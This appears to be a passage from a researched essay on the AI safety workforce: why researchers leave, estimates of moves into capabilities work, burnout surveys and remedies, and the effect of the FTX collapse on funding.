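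The other was Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI and left as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In an essay for *The New York Times*, she argued that advertising would give the company an incentive to exploit what people had confided to its chatbot. She had joined to help OpenAI anticipate the problems AI would cause, but thought it had stopped asking the questions she wanted to answer. Her work covered the design and pricing of AI models as well as early safety policy, so a narrow definition of safety research might exclude her.

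### Reasons for leaving and what they imply

Leike, Kokotajlo and Hitzig all objected to how their employer was behaving. People who leave for this reason often still want to do the work, so they have reason to look for it elsewhere. The field may lose only a few months of their work and whatever influence they had inside the company. That influence can matter a great deal if outsiders cannot affect how the company trains and releases its models.

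Pay mostly affects which company employs someone. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan about large cash offers from rivals and the appeal of owning shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. They also described low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. Staff who had joined to do open-ended science disliked the growing emphasis on products, and Zeki's researchers thought tighter rules on publishing papers had made the laboratory less attractive. These accounts concern research staff in general, but for a safety researcher the particular danger is that the highest offer is for a capabilities job.

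Companies also have an interest in how people explain these decisions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that several of his employees had refused even to speak to Mark Zuckerberg. Jackson reports that Amodei thought Meta was trying to buy commitment to a mission, something he believed was not for sale. Commitment may well have kept people at Anthropic, but they also held shares in one of the world's fastest-growing companies, and retention figures can't separate the two motives.

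None of the people described above publicly gave exhaustion as their main reason for leaving, but this is very weak evidence that exhaustion is rare. Someone worn out by a job has little reason to publish a letter about it, and might worry that the next employer would read it. Disagreement can also cause exhaustion, as when a team spends months fighting for resources, and a resignation statement may then mention only the disagreement. A researcher who leaves exhausted may also recover and return.

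A researcher may also stop believing that her work helps, perhaps because she concludes that her methods won't work on more capable systems or that companies will ignore the results. Sharma's letter comes closest to this, though he wrote about values and the state of the world and did not argue that safeguards research was useless. Losing a researcher this way is harder to reverse than losing one to a quarrel with an employer, because a new job in the same field doesn't solve the problem.

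Publicised exits are a poor guide to how common each reason for leaving is. Suppose 20 safety researchers leave their jobs, four because they disagree with their employer and 16 because of pay, illness, family or boredom. If three of the four explain their departure publicly but only one of the 16 does, three quarters of the public explanations will be about disagreement, although it caused only a fifth of the departures.

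The reasons people give for leaving can also understate safety disagreements. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the requirement after journalists revealed it. Before then, some people who left over safety disagreements may have given a bland reason or none.

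Journalists also have more reason to report on famous people and on groups whose members have almost all left. Meta's 2023 paper introducing Llama, its family of AI models, had 14 authors, and Jackson notes that only three were still at the company by August 2025. That is 21% retention in about two and a half years, compared with SignalFire's 64% over two years for Meta as a whole. Both figures may be correct, but journalists would not have reported on the Llama group if 12 of the 14 had stayed.

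### Estimates of moves into capabilities work

Most people who leave for capabilities jobs do not announce it. The available estimates of how many people make this move come from training programmes, and they measure different things.

| Estimate | Group | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS's 2024 survey | 72 alumni who replied | People currently working or interning on AI capabilities | 1.4% |
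| Clay's profile data | 647 people from nine fellowships | People at frontier laboratories outside the safety teams | About 4.5% |
| A later comment from MATS's side | MATS alumni | Capabilities roles compared with safety roles | One for every eight |

The survey's 1.4% is one person out of 72 respondents. Even if they were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true share of up to about 7.5%. Alumni who had gone into capabilities work may also have been less willing to tell a safety programme. If five of the roughly 85 people who didn't reply were doing such work, the share among all alumni would be about 3.8%.

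Clay's figure represents about 30 people. He counted anyone at a frontier laboratory who wasn't explicitly on a safety team, which could include people in policy, security or recruitment who don't make models more powerful. His definition also leaves out people who build AI systems at smaller companies. He gave the figure in reply to a reader who thought the split between safety and other roles at these laboratories was critical to judging a programme. He also offered to look at the split again in more detail.

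The 8:1 ratio appears in a comment on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), a post by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that supports MATS. The comment refers to "our alumni" and revises an estimate from a 2023 post by Kidd, who has helped lead MATS since 2022, so he probably wrote it. It attributes the ratio to MATS data that follow people's careers over time, but gives no counts, dates or definitions, which are needed to check the ratio.

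If alumni in safety roles outnumber those in capabilities roles 8 to 1, about 11% of the two groups combined work on capabilities. The share of all alumni is lower because some are in neither kind of role. If 75–80% of alumni are in safety roles, as MATS's public figures suggest, then 9–10% are in capabilities roles. But the comment compares numbers of people employed, which may exclude independent researchers. If it does, and 49% of alumni have safety jobs, as in the 2024 survey, the capabilities share is about 6%.

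Excluding independent researchers, the 2024 survey found about 35 people in safety jobs and one in a capabilities job. A second person in capabilities would have cut this ratio to about 17:1, so the fall to 8:1 in the later data may be less alarming than it looks. The later data may also include alumni who didn't answer the survey, more recent graduates, or people who have changed jobs since 2024. If the data include every job an alumnus has held, someone who spent a year on capabilities and then returned to safety would be counted on both sides of the ratio.

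None of the estimates is a yearly rate. Like the alumni surveys, they combine people who never found a safety job with people who left one.

### What a move to capabilities costs

When a researcher moves into capabilities work, the field loses them just as it would if they went to work at a bank, but people disagree about what other effects of the move to count.

The most common worry about people who move into capabilities work is that they bring dangerous AI closer. One commenter on the capacity-building post said this was their main concern about training programmes. Another thought that earlier field-building efforts had, loosely speaking, led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. This commenter argued that the efforts had probably done much more harm than good so far if those companies are counted, though it wasn't clear that they should be.

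One reply was that anyone who blames the movement for speeding up these companies should also credit it for the wider effort to prevent catastrophe, and that AI now attracts so much outside money and interest that a few extra recruits can have little effect on its pace. The second point is stronger for future programmes than for past ones, since the early field may have influenced companies that were still small or did not yet exist.

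In a 2023 post, *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*, MATS estimated that one additional typical MATS scholar working on safety was worth five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers. It reasoned that most capabilities researchers work on things that hardly matter for catastrophic risk, such as generating images, and that safety still had more easy problems left to solve. The 2026 comment raised the figure to about 100, though its writer thought ten was also reasonable.

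These estimates are for a typical capabilities researcher, but MATS alumni are a highly selected group, and the people Clay counted worked at the laboratories building the most advanced models. Someone who speeds up the training of such a model may hasten dangerous AI far more than someone who improves image generation.

The 2023 post also argued that most scholars would have worked in AI anyway, because the typical scholar was already a graduate student in computer science, mathematics or physics. If so, MATS isn't fully responsible for the effect of scholars who go on to capabilities work. This supports MATS's case for its own programme, but it doesn't reduce the field's loss when someone leaves a safety team after five years.

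Another defence of training programmes compares the sizes of the two fields. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme sends 500 graduates into each field, the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1. But this assumes that safety depends on the ratio. If a disaster becomes likely once capabilities researchers have made a certain amount of progress, another 500 of them could bring it forward no matter how many safety researchers there are. A commenter in a separate discussion similarly argued that 100 capabilities researchers could cause a catastrophe before 10,000 safety researchers had worked out how to prevent it.

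Some people see the move as a partial gain, because a capabilities researcher who understands the risks might notice a dangerous result, argue for more testing or later return to safety work. The defender of training programmes quoted above thought such people probably had a positive effect overall, but accepted that they might also use insights from safety research to build more powerful systems. Neither side offered data on what former safety researchers do after joining capabilities teams.

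### The 8:1 ratio under different weights

How much these disagreements matter depends on the size of the numbers. Let one safety researcher's work be worth 1, and let w be the harm done by one capabilities researcher on the same scale. At the 8:1 ratio, eight safety researchers and one capabilities researcher have a net value of 8 − w. If the capabilities researcher instead spreads safety knowledge and does a tenth as much good as a safety researcher, the total is 8.1.

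Some critics say the eight people in safety jobs also advance capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, grew partly out of safety research and helped turn language models into popular commercial products. In the podcast interview, Kidd describes a widely shared plan to build AI systems that speed up alignment research more than capabilities research. The plan depends on maintaining that difference, because systems that can write code and run experiments for one purpose can probably do so for the other.

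One commenter on the capacity-building post objected more specifically that techniques that make today's models reliable could speed up AI development without ever leading to techniques that work on much more capable systems. In that case, a lot of apparent safety progress could do more harm than good. The commenter had once believed an extreme version of this but no longer did.

To include the objection, let s be the harm that one safety researcher does by advancing capabilities, as a share of the harm done by a capabilities researcher. The net value of the nine alumni becomes

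8 − w(1 + 8s)

The last column of the table uses s = 0.25, a figure chosen for illustration.

| Harm done by one capabilities researcher (w) | Net value if safety work adds nothing to capabilities | Net value if each safety researcher does a quarter as much harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.01 (the 2026 comment's estimate) | 7.99 | 7.97 |
| 0.1 (the low end of harm in the 2023 estimate) | 7.9 | 7.7 |
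| 0.2 (the high end of harm in the 2023 estimate) | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 5.0 | −1.0 |
| 8 | 0 | −16.0 |

With any weight that MATS or the later comment proposed, the one person in capabilities hardly changes the total. If safety work adds nothing to capabilities, that person would have to do eight times as much harm as one safety researcher does good to cancel out the eight safety researchers. If each safety researcher also does a quarter as much harm as the person in capabilities, this break-even weight falls from 8 to about 2.7. If each does half as much harm, it falls to 1.6.

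In the last column, the eight people in safety jobs account for two thirds of the total harm, so anyone who thinks capabilities researchers do a lot of harm has reason to look more closely at what those eight are doing.

The weight given to harm from capabilities work also affects how much an established team loses through attrition. Suppose 4.5% of its researchers leave the field each year and a quarter of those go into capabilities work. If each of them does a tenth as much harm as a safety researcher does good, the yearly loss is equivalent to 4.6% of the team, slightly more than the 4.5% it would be if none of them went into capabilities work. The loss rises to 5.6% if the harm equals a safety researcher's contribution, and to 13.5% if it is eight times as large.

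## Surveys of burnout and strain

People who leave a job because they are exhausted rarely say why, so most evidence about exhaustion in AI safety comes from surveys of people still working. These surveys can identify researchers who have kept their jobs but get less done, though they are much weaker evidence of who will leave.

### How researchers measure burnout

The World Health Organization (WHO) describes burnout as a syndrome caused by chronic, badly managed stress at work. It has three parts: exhaustion, mental distance from the job or cynicism about it, and a sense of achieving little. The WHO classes burnout as an occupational phenomenon rather than a medical condition, so someone can be burned out without having a diagnosable disorder.

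Most studies use the Maslach Burnout Inventory, which Christina Maslach and Susan Jackson introduced in *The measurement of experienced burnout* (1981). The version for caring professions has 22 statements, such as "I feel emotionally drained from my work". People rate how often each one applies, from never to every day, and their answers produce a separate score for each of the three parts of burnout. To validate a scale, researchers check that related statements get similar answers, that scores stay fairly stable from week to week, and that people with high scores also have the problems burnout is expected to cause, such as more sick leave.

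Even with a validated scale, researchers have to decide what score counts as burnout. *Prevalence of Burnout Among Physicians* (Rotenstein et al., 2018) reviewed 182 studies, most of which used some version of the Maslach Burnout Inventory. The studies used at least 142 different definitions of burnout or its parts, and their estimates of the share of doctors with burnout ranged from 0% to 80.5%.

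A single survey question can identify burnout fairly accurately if it is well designed. In *Using a Single Item to Measure Burnout in Primary Care Staff* (2015), Dolan and colleagues asked about 5,400 health workers to choose among five descriptions, from enjoying work with no symptoms to feeling completely burned out. The question identified 83% of the people whom the Maslach Burnout Inventory's exhaustion scale classed as burned out, and wrongly flagged about 13% of the others. But this result is for a question whose answers each described a particular state, and the comparison covered only exhaustion.

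Loose wording can greatly change a survey's reported result. In the National Academies' *Impact of Burnout on the STEMM Workforce* (2025), the record of a workshop on careers in science, engineering and medicine, the sociologist Youngjoo Cha cites a finding that 57% of American workers experience emotional exhaustion and mental disengagement. In the American Psychological Association's 2023 survey, the source of the figure, 57% of workers reported at least one effect of work stress from a list, but only 31% reported emotional exhaustion.

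### The 2026 survey

The closest thing to a burnout survey of AI safety also covers several other fields. Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement website ClearerThinking.org, described it in a podcast episode published by 80,000 Hours in July 2026. His team surveyed people working on existential risk, animal welfare and building the effective altruism community. Between about 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some respondents didn't finish. Rodriguez (2026), the episode's host, puts the total at about 80 in her summary. Most respondents were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

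| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough for the job) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| At least moderate harm to their effectiveness | 52% |
| Having considered cutting back or leaving | 45% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Depression or hopelessness | 29% |
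| Relationship difficulties connected to work | 28% |
| Fear of death (their own or other people's) | 22% |

The median respondent reported six difficulties from a list. Greenberg also reported that very few appeared to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression. He interpreted the results to mean that most people in these fields find the work psychologically hard without becoming ill, which seems right but incomplete.

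The 59% figure for burnout is hard to interpret. Greenberg described it as the share with "some experience with burnout" and noted that the word means different things to different people. It could include someone who had a bad few months three years ago and has been fine since, so it can't be compared with a result from the Maslach inventory, or even from Dolan's single question.

The 59% figure has a margin of error of nine to twelve percentage points from sampling alone. Self-selection could matter more, because a questionnaire about psychological challenges is likely to attract people who have experienced them. If people with experience of burnout were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, 59% of respondents would correspond to 42% of the people the survey reached. The survey also probably missed people who had already burned out and left the field, which would bias the figure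 downward.

The list of options probably raised some of the numbers too. Fear of death was selected by 22% of respondents, but only about 9% mentioned it when they could describe their challenges in their own words. About 13% mentioned loneliness or relationships in those written answers. A couple of people complained that they had no way to say the work had improved their mental health. One of the strongest patterns Rodriguez saw in the written answers was that anxiety fell once people started doing something about the problem that worried them.

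The results Greenberg reported combine all respondents, so they don't show whether AI safety staff are more or less strained than people who work on factory farming.

### Output lost while people stay

In August 2026 Julian Hazell, who works on AI safety and has written about his own anxiety over it, argued from these results that the field should value keeping people effective as highly as recruiting them. Funders pay a lot to bring in one more researcher. If ten existing researchers each get a tenth more done, the field gains about as much work without having to train or supervise an extra person.

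Hazell guessed that reducing the output lost to poor mental health by one percentage point would be worth at least millions of dollars, and maybe tens of millions. The lower end is easy to defend. On the 2025 estimate of 1,100 full-time staff, one percentage point is 11 person-years of work every year. Assuming a person-year costs $250,000 in salary and overheads, hiring people to do the same work would cost about $2.75 million a year. Spending $10 million would make sense if the improvement lasted nearly four years, or if a year of safety work were worth about $900,000.

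Hazell asked Claude Fable 5, an AI model, to estimate how much output the field is losing and got 6–7%, with an 80% interval of roughly 3–13%. He had only skimmed the resulting report, but he thought its conclusion fairly reasonable and suspected that the true loss was larger. The estimate deserves very little weight. The survey can't confirm it because it's unclear how much lost output "moderate" harm to effectiveness represents. If the 52% who reported such harm lose a tenth of their output and nobody else loses any, the total loss is about 5%, but if they lose a quarter, it is 13%.

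Still, the range helps show how strain would affect a recruit's value. If a recruit loses a share b of her output while she stays, her expected years of service, measured at full capacity, are multiplied by 1 − b. With 4.5% annual attrition and a ten-year horizon, she would supply 8.1 years of work at full capacity, or the equivalent of 7.5 if she lost 6.5% of her output. Attrition would have to rise from 4.5% to 6.0% a year to cause the same loss. The table gives the equivalent attrition rate for other cases, starting from 4.5%.

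| Horizon | 3% of output lost | 6.5% lost | 13% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 7.6% | 11.4% | 19.0% |
| 10 years | 5.2% | 6.0% | 7.6% |
| 24 years | 4.8% | 5.2% | 6.0% |

Strain matters most, relative to departures, when little time is left for the important work, because a tired researcher gets less done immediately, while a higher attrition rate takes years to empty a team. Someone who expects that work to be over by 2028 should therefore worry more about how well current staff are working than about how many will leave by then.

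One reader objected that Hazell's argument treated the loss too simply. People change careers and work hard on AI safety because they believe the stakes are enormous and too few people are helping, and the same belief makes them anxious. Removing the belief would also remove the extra effort, so the 6–7% figure, even if accurate, would overstate what anyone could recover. The objection doesn't apply to sources of stress that motivate nobody, such as a vague manager or a contract that is about to end.

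### Catastrophic risk or insecure jobs

Respondents' written comments offer some support for the view that the subject matter itself causes the strain. One wrote that the world's problems never run out, so "no amount of work registers as enough". Therapists who treat people in these fields told Rodriguez about clients who live in a constant state of low-grade emergency, compulsively check the news and feel unable to stop working. Over several years, some fall into a cycle of intense work and collapse.

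*6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* uses case sketches to make a similar argument. In one, Bella is frightened that nobody knows how to control advanced AI or how long there is to find out. Her psychotherapist treats the fear as irrational, which leaves her more anxious and more alone. In another, an interpretability researcher has let AI safety take over his life and identity. He even has a tattoo of a paperclip, which refers to a well-known thought experiment about a destructive AI. *Knowing too much alone* compares the distress to that of climate scientists, who also watch evidence accumulate for a disaster that most people around them aren't thinking about. Its author had found no study of people in AI safety and acknowledged reasoning by analogy.

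Others see nothing unusual about the strain. *Positive effects of EA on mental health* notes that burnout is widespread in medicine, teaching and social work, and that most fields have some story about why they are bad for people. A reader discussing Hazell's argument suggested that AI safety had simply reproduced the long hours, competition for status and uncertain prospects of an early academic career, and added that the more romantic explanation is also the more flattering one.

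The reader's comparison figures came from a chatbot and need some care. One of them, that 51% of postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns, matches *Nature*'s 2020 survey of more than 7,600 postdocs. It is higher than the 45% in Greenberg's survey, even though his question also counted people who had only thought of cutting back. But *Nature* ran its survey during the first summer of the pandemic, and its respondents, like Greenberg's, were self-selected.

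The chatbot also reported that 24% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms of depression and 17% of anxiety, and it attributed both figures to nine studies of 15,626 students. Both percentages match those in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation among Ph.D. students* (Satinsky and colleagues, 2021), but only the anxiety figure came from those nine studies. The depression figure came from 16 studies of 23,469 students.

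Satinsky and colleagues counted PhD students who scored above a cutoff on a screening questionnaire, while Greenberg's survey counted respondents who selected depression or hopelessness (29%) or anxiety or worry (54%). It is better to compare the PhD figures with Greenberg's remark that very few of his respondents appeared to have a disorder, and on that comparison the PhD students were worse off. Other figures in the chatbot's list are even weaker comparisons. Its nearest match for difficulty switching off was the share of PhD students who ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns, and its loneliness figure came from 222 doctoral researchers in the Berlin area during the pandemic.

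There is better evidence that academic working conditions harm people even without worries about existential risk. *Work organization and mental health problems in PhD students* (Levecque et al., 2017) surveyed 3,659 PhD students in Flanders and found that 32% were at risk of a common psychiatric disorder, well above the share among other highly educated people. The risk varied with job demands, control over the work, conflict between work and family, and the supervisor's leadership style. *The impact of PhD studies on mental health* (Bergvall et al., 2024) used Swedish national records to follow students from before they enrolled. By the fifth year after they started, their use of psychiatric medication had risen by about 40% from its level before enrolment. Because the study used records, its results do not depend on who chose to answer a survey.

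Another reader objected that the comparison with academia supports the case for a special burden. Academia has low pay, too many PhDs and little job security. If AI safety is much better funded and its people are still as anxious, something else must be making them anxious.

Zsolt Kelly Bene replied that much of the AI safety workforce lacks that security because many people move between short fellowships and grants. He accepted that some fellowships pay well, but thought AI safety work very closely resembled postdoctoral work and might even be less stable, since a postdoc usually lasts years and a fellowship months. He concluded only that similar rates of distress are poor evidence that catastrophic risk contributes little to it, which seems fair.

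Research on other scientific jobs fits his account. Cha's review for the National Academies lists contract work, job insecurity and the expectation of total dedication among the causes of burnout. She also found that a strong sense of calling protects some people from burnout, which may be why some of Greenberg's respondents felt better after they began working on the problem.

Ordinary working conditions are currently the better-supported explanation, because the evidence for them comes from large samples and national records from a similar kind of career, while the evidence for a special burden is testimony. Greenberg's results also tend to support this explanation, since far more people reported imposter syndrome than fear of death. But high stakes could harm people through guilt instead of fear. A programme manager who has worked with many people in AI safety suspects that burnout is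 common even among those who don't work the longest hours, because it is hard to justify stopping when the work might save lives.

A survey could help separate the two explanations by recording each person's contract type. If insecurity is the main cause, AI safety researchers with permanent jobs should be about as healthy as permanent staff elsewhere in machine learning; if the subject matter is, they should be noticeably worse off. The answer would affect what funders pay for, since a therapist who takes AI risk seriously might help Bella but wouldn't make researchers' funding more secure.

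### Thoughts of leaving and actual departures

Most of the 45% who had considered cutting back or leaving are likely to still be in the field a year later. If 4.5% of people leave the field each year, and all of them come from that group, only a tenth of the group leaves in any given year.

No one appears to have surveyed AI safety staff about burnout and then tracked who left, but researchers have done this with doctors. In *Estimating institutional physician turnover attributable to self-reported burnout and associated financial burden* (2018), Hamidi and colleagues took a 2013 survey of Stanford physicians and checked two years later who still worked there. About 26% had reported burnout. Roughly 21% of that group had left, compared with 10% of the others, so physicians who reported burnout were 2.1 times as likely to leave (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.3). The link remained after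 they adjusted for specialty, working hours, sleep problems, anxiety and depression.

Burnout therefore predicted departure, but nearly four in five of the burned-out doctors stayed, and most of those who left had not reported burnout. Even if burnout caused the whole difference between the groups, it accounted for only about 22% of departures.

Other research finds a weaker or less consistent link. Willard-Grace and colleagues (2019), in *Burnout and Health Care Workforce Turnover*, followed 740 clinicians and other staff in two primary care systems in San Francisco for two to three years. The odds of leaving were about 1.6 times as high for clinicians with burnout as for those without it. Among the receptionists, medical assistants and other staff, burnout didn't predict departure, although 41% of them left. Perhaps people in lower-paid jobs leave for so many other reasons that burnout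 makes little difference.

Intention to quit usually predicts quitting better than exhaustion does. *A Meta-Analysis of Antecedents and Correlates of Employee Turnover* (Griffeth, Hom and Gaertner, 2000) combined decades of research and found a moderate correlation, about 0.38, between stated intention to quit and quitting. Having once considered cutting back is a much weaker commitment, so it should be a weaker predictor.

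These studies also counted departures from an employer, and a doctor who leaves Stanford can still practise medicine elsewhere. At the National Academies workshop, the economist Lonnie Golden listed, as a question for future research, whether people who leave take another job, change fields or stop working altogether.

If the Stanford ratio did apply to departures from AI safety, burnout would matter, though not overwhelmingly. If 30% of researchers are burned out at any time and leave at twice the rate of their colleagues, average attrition of 4.5% a year implies annual rates of 6.9% for the burned-out group and 3.5% for everyone else. Removing burnout would at best lower the field's attrition to 3.5%, which would raise expected service over ten years from 8.1 years to 8.5.

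Combining this with the output lost while people stay doesn't count the same harm twice, because the 4.5% already includes people who leave through burnout. With a 6.5% loss of output, a recruit supplies 7.5 effective years out of ten. Without burnout or the lost output, she would supply 8.5, about 12% more. Slightly over half of the gain comes from better work by people who would have stayed anyway. But burnout might push more people out of AI safety than out of medicine, because a machine learning researcher can often leave safety work for higher pay, while doctors have spent a decade or more qualifying and earn less in most other jobs.

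### Remedies

Greenberg's team asked people what had helped them most. Therapy, medication and talking to friends and family ranked highest among people who had tried them. Respondents advised newcomers to aim for a pace they could keep up, have friends outside the field, and act on early warning signs such as bad sleep. This advice is sensible, but people who recover while seeing a therapist can't know how they would have done without one.

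Controlled studies deal with that problem, and again most of them concern doctors. Panagioti and colleagues (2017) combined 19 of them, covering 1,550 physicians, in *Controlled Interventions to Reduce Burnout in Physicians*. The average benefit was a small 0.29 standard deviations, or about three points on the Maslach exhaustion scale, which runs from 0 to 54. Changes to the workplace, such as rescheduled shifts or a lighter workload, had an effect of 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 for programmes that taught individuals to cope, for example through mindfulness.

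That agrees with Cha's view that workplace-level changes are the most promising, and with her scepticism about giving employees a spa day. It is also awkward for a small field that usually responds by pointing people towards a coach or therapist.

Individual help can still do some good. In *Effect of a Professional Coaching Intervention on the Well-being and Distress of Physicians* (2019), Dyrbye and colleagues randomly assigned half of 88 physicians to six telephone coaching sessions, about three and a half hours in total. After five months, the coached group's exhaustion scores had fallen by 5.2 points, while the control group's had risen by 1.5. Job satisfaction and cynicism towards patients didn't clearly improve. The trial was too short to show whether the coached doctors stayed longer in their jobs.

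Rethink Wellbeing, a charity founded in 2023 within the effective altruism community, makes the boldest claims about helping people close to AI safety. In its programme, the CBT Lab, groups of four to six people work with a trained facilitator through a book based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour. The charity's operations lead says the programme could add 4 to 8 productive hours a week. In one year's results, the charity reported gains equivalent to about eight extra working hours, around six of them "impactful", and a 20–30% fall in symptoms of depression and anxiety.

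An earlier calculation for 42 participants shows how such a number can arise. Their average working week rose from 23 hours before the programme to 28 afterwards. They also said that mental health problems interfered less with the hours they worked, which the charity counted as another 3.6 hours. The two gains add up to 8.6 hours a week, an increase of 37%.

More than half of the gain comes from longer hours. That counts as recovery for someone who had been too depressed to work full-time, but five more hours a week would be a bad result for a researcher who already works 50 and can't switch off. People who start at 23 hours a week also have far more room to improve than most full-time safety staff.

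The CBT Lab's figures have no comparison group. According to *How the CBT Lab Amplifies Effective Altruists' Impact*, participants rated themselves on standard psychological scales in one survey before the programme and another later. People tend to sign up for help when they feel worst, and many would have felt better weeks later without it. Participants who were grateful to their group may also have rated themselves generously, and those who dropped out were probably less likely to complete the second survey.

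The claim is also hard to reconcile with the estimate of lost output. Six extra hours in a 40-hour week is a 15% increase. If a third of the field took part and gained that much, total output would rise by 5%, nearly all of the 6–7% loss that Hazell's AI model estimated. Either the field loses much more than that, or typical safety researchers would gain much less than the CBT Lab's participants reported. The second seems more likely, given how few hours the participants were working when they started.

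Rethink Wellbeing has planned a stronger test, registered as *Global Controlled Trial on Effects of an Online Self Help Program*, with an expected 150 participants in four groups. However, participants were not assigned at random, and everyone knew which group they were in. No results from a randomised trial of the programme appear to be public. The charity could randomise fairly easily whenever more people apply than there are places, by drawing lots and offering the others a place a few months later.

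Getting people to use the available help may be as hard as proving that it works. One professional coach counted 80 providers in a directory for the effective altruism community, but in nearly five years had received only about a dozen enquiries from community members outside conferences. Hazell tried the existing lists when looking for a therapist and didn't find them very useful. He suggested a better-maintained network of clinicians who know the field, training for managers, and less admiration for people who never stop working, though he wasn't sure how much any of this would help.

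If Bene is right about insecurity, longer contracts would be the obvious remedy, and funders could test them without paying for therapy. A funder could give two years of support instead of one to a randomly chosen half of its successful applicants, then compare the two groups' burnout scores after nine months and the share of each still in the field after three years.

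## Funding shocks and the sudden loss of colleagues

It is hard to tell from ordinary records whether short contracts drive researchers away, because the ones who lose their funding are often those whose work was going badly, and some would have left anyway. A sudden outside event, such as a funder's bankruptcy or a colleague's death, affects people for reasons that have little to do with their own work. If those affected then leave more often than similar people who were not, the event is probably the reason.

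The comparison is necessary because people also leave in years without a funding shock. If 20% of a bankrupt funder's grantees left the field within two years, and 15% of another funder's grantees left over the same period, the bankruptcy would explain about five percentage points of the 20%.

### The collapse of FTX

AI safety had a funding shock in November 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its charitable arm, the Future Fund, had launched that February and planned to give away at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, in its first year. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, the fund had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments by June. Fortune (2022) reported that it had awarded $160 million by 1 September. The EA Forum's *Future Fund* page gives a lower total of about $100 million in grants, perhaps because it excludes investments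 or money the fund promised but never paid.

AI safety received a minority of this. In *How FTX's collapse impacts AI*, the education company DeepLearning.AI puts the amount set aside for AI safety at $30 million, including $1.25 million for the Alignment Research Center, a research charity. At $250,000 per person-year, $30 million would pay for 120 person-years of work, at a time when the field had about 400 full-time staff. The sudden loss was smaller because some grantees already had their money. FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic, which already had its money, unlike a researcher waiting for the next instalment.

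The Future Fund's team resigned as FTX collapsed, and warned grantees that the fund probably could not honour its commitments. The American Bankruptcy Institute counted at least 20 researchers at leading universities with grants of more than $100,000 each. PYMNTS, a financial news site, reported that some researchers had to abandon PhD programmes. Larger organisations could cope better. The news organisation ProPublica, which was expecting two more payments from a separate Bankman-Fried foundation, told its staff it would continue the work with other resources.

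These accounts don't show how many people left AI safety. But the Future Fund published its grants, so a researcher could compare recipients who had been paid in full by November 2022 with those still waiting for some of their money. The same funder had chosen both groups, and payment timing probably had little to do with how committed a recipient was. Recipients would have to say when they were paid, but most would be easy to look up by name.

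The collapse also damaged confidence in the effective altruism community, to which many AI safety staff belong. When Rethink Priorities surveyed the community that December, satisfaction had fallen slightly, and around half of respondents said the crisis had given them concerns about the community, its leaders or its central organisations. A year later, David Moss, Jamie Elsey and Willem Sleegers (2024), in *Updates on community health survey results*, found average satisfaction of 6.77 out of 10, compared with 6.99 shortly after the collapse and 7.16 in the *EA Survey 2022*.

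Of the 398 people who took the later survey, 39% had become less engaged over the previous year and 29% more engaged. Only 4.3% had stopped working on any effective altruist projects, and 2.5% had stopped donating. Moss and colleagues warn that people who had withdrawn were probably much less likely to answer. If those who had stopped working on projects were a quarter as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be about 15%.

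It's also unclear how much of this FTX caused. Everyone in the community lived through the collapse, so there was no unaffected group for comparison, and other troubles followed in the next year, including the crisis on OpenAI's board. Among respondents who explained their dissatisfaction, 13% called FTX a very important reason, and 16% said the same of too much focus on AI and other long-term risks, a complaint that AI safety staff are less likely to share.

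### Why the headcounts show no dip

The field kept growing after the collapse. Of the 1,100 full-time staff in the 2025 headcount, about 600 did technical work and 500 worked in policy, governance and advocacy, compared with 2022 estimates of 300 and 100.

The number of people in the field grew by about 40% a year on average. If the collapse had pushed out 40 of the 400 people then in the field, growth at that rate would have replaced them in under four months, and a yearly count would probably have missed the loss.

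The headcount also misses departures because it applies a single staff figure to each organisation for every year from its founding to its closure, if it has closed. The yearly totals can therefore fall only when an organisation closes. If a charity with 15 staff lost six when a grant fell through and hired six others a year later, its entry would be 15 throughout. Only three of the 70 technical organisations have closing dates, all in 2024, and they account for 25 posts.

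Using one staff figure for every year also inflates the totals for earlier years. By this method, the technical organisations that existed by the end of 2022 had about 400 staff, a third more than the 300 estimated that year. Technical staff doubled by 2025 if the original estimate is right, but grew by only about half if the reconstructed figure is. Neither figure is very precise, and the list includes Apart Research twice, with 10 posts and then 40.

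Some of the apparent growth on the policy side probably comes from counting more broadly. About 250 of the policy posts counted in 2025 are at organisations founded by 2021, which is two and a half times the estimate for the whole policy side in 2022. Some of these organisations have grown since then. But the headcount includes 25 staff at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where a researcher thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant to the risks from very advanced AI.

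The people most exposed to the FTX collapse are the least likely to appear in these totals. The headcount covers organisations and only a few individuals, so it never included most independent researchers living on personal grants and would not fall if they left. Organisations founded in 2023 or later account for about 240 of the technical posts in 2025. The largest of these employers is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with 50 technical staff. Its arrival raised the total, but an independent researcher in another country who had lost a grant may not have been able to work there.

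### When a grant arrives late

American biomedical research provides much better evidence on funding gaps. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied the R01, the most common research grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). An R01 usually supports a laboratory for four or five years, after which the lead scientist can apply to renew it. Even a successful renewal may come through late, for example because Congress was slow to pass a budget or because the scientist had to revise and resubmit the application.

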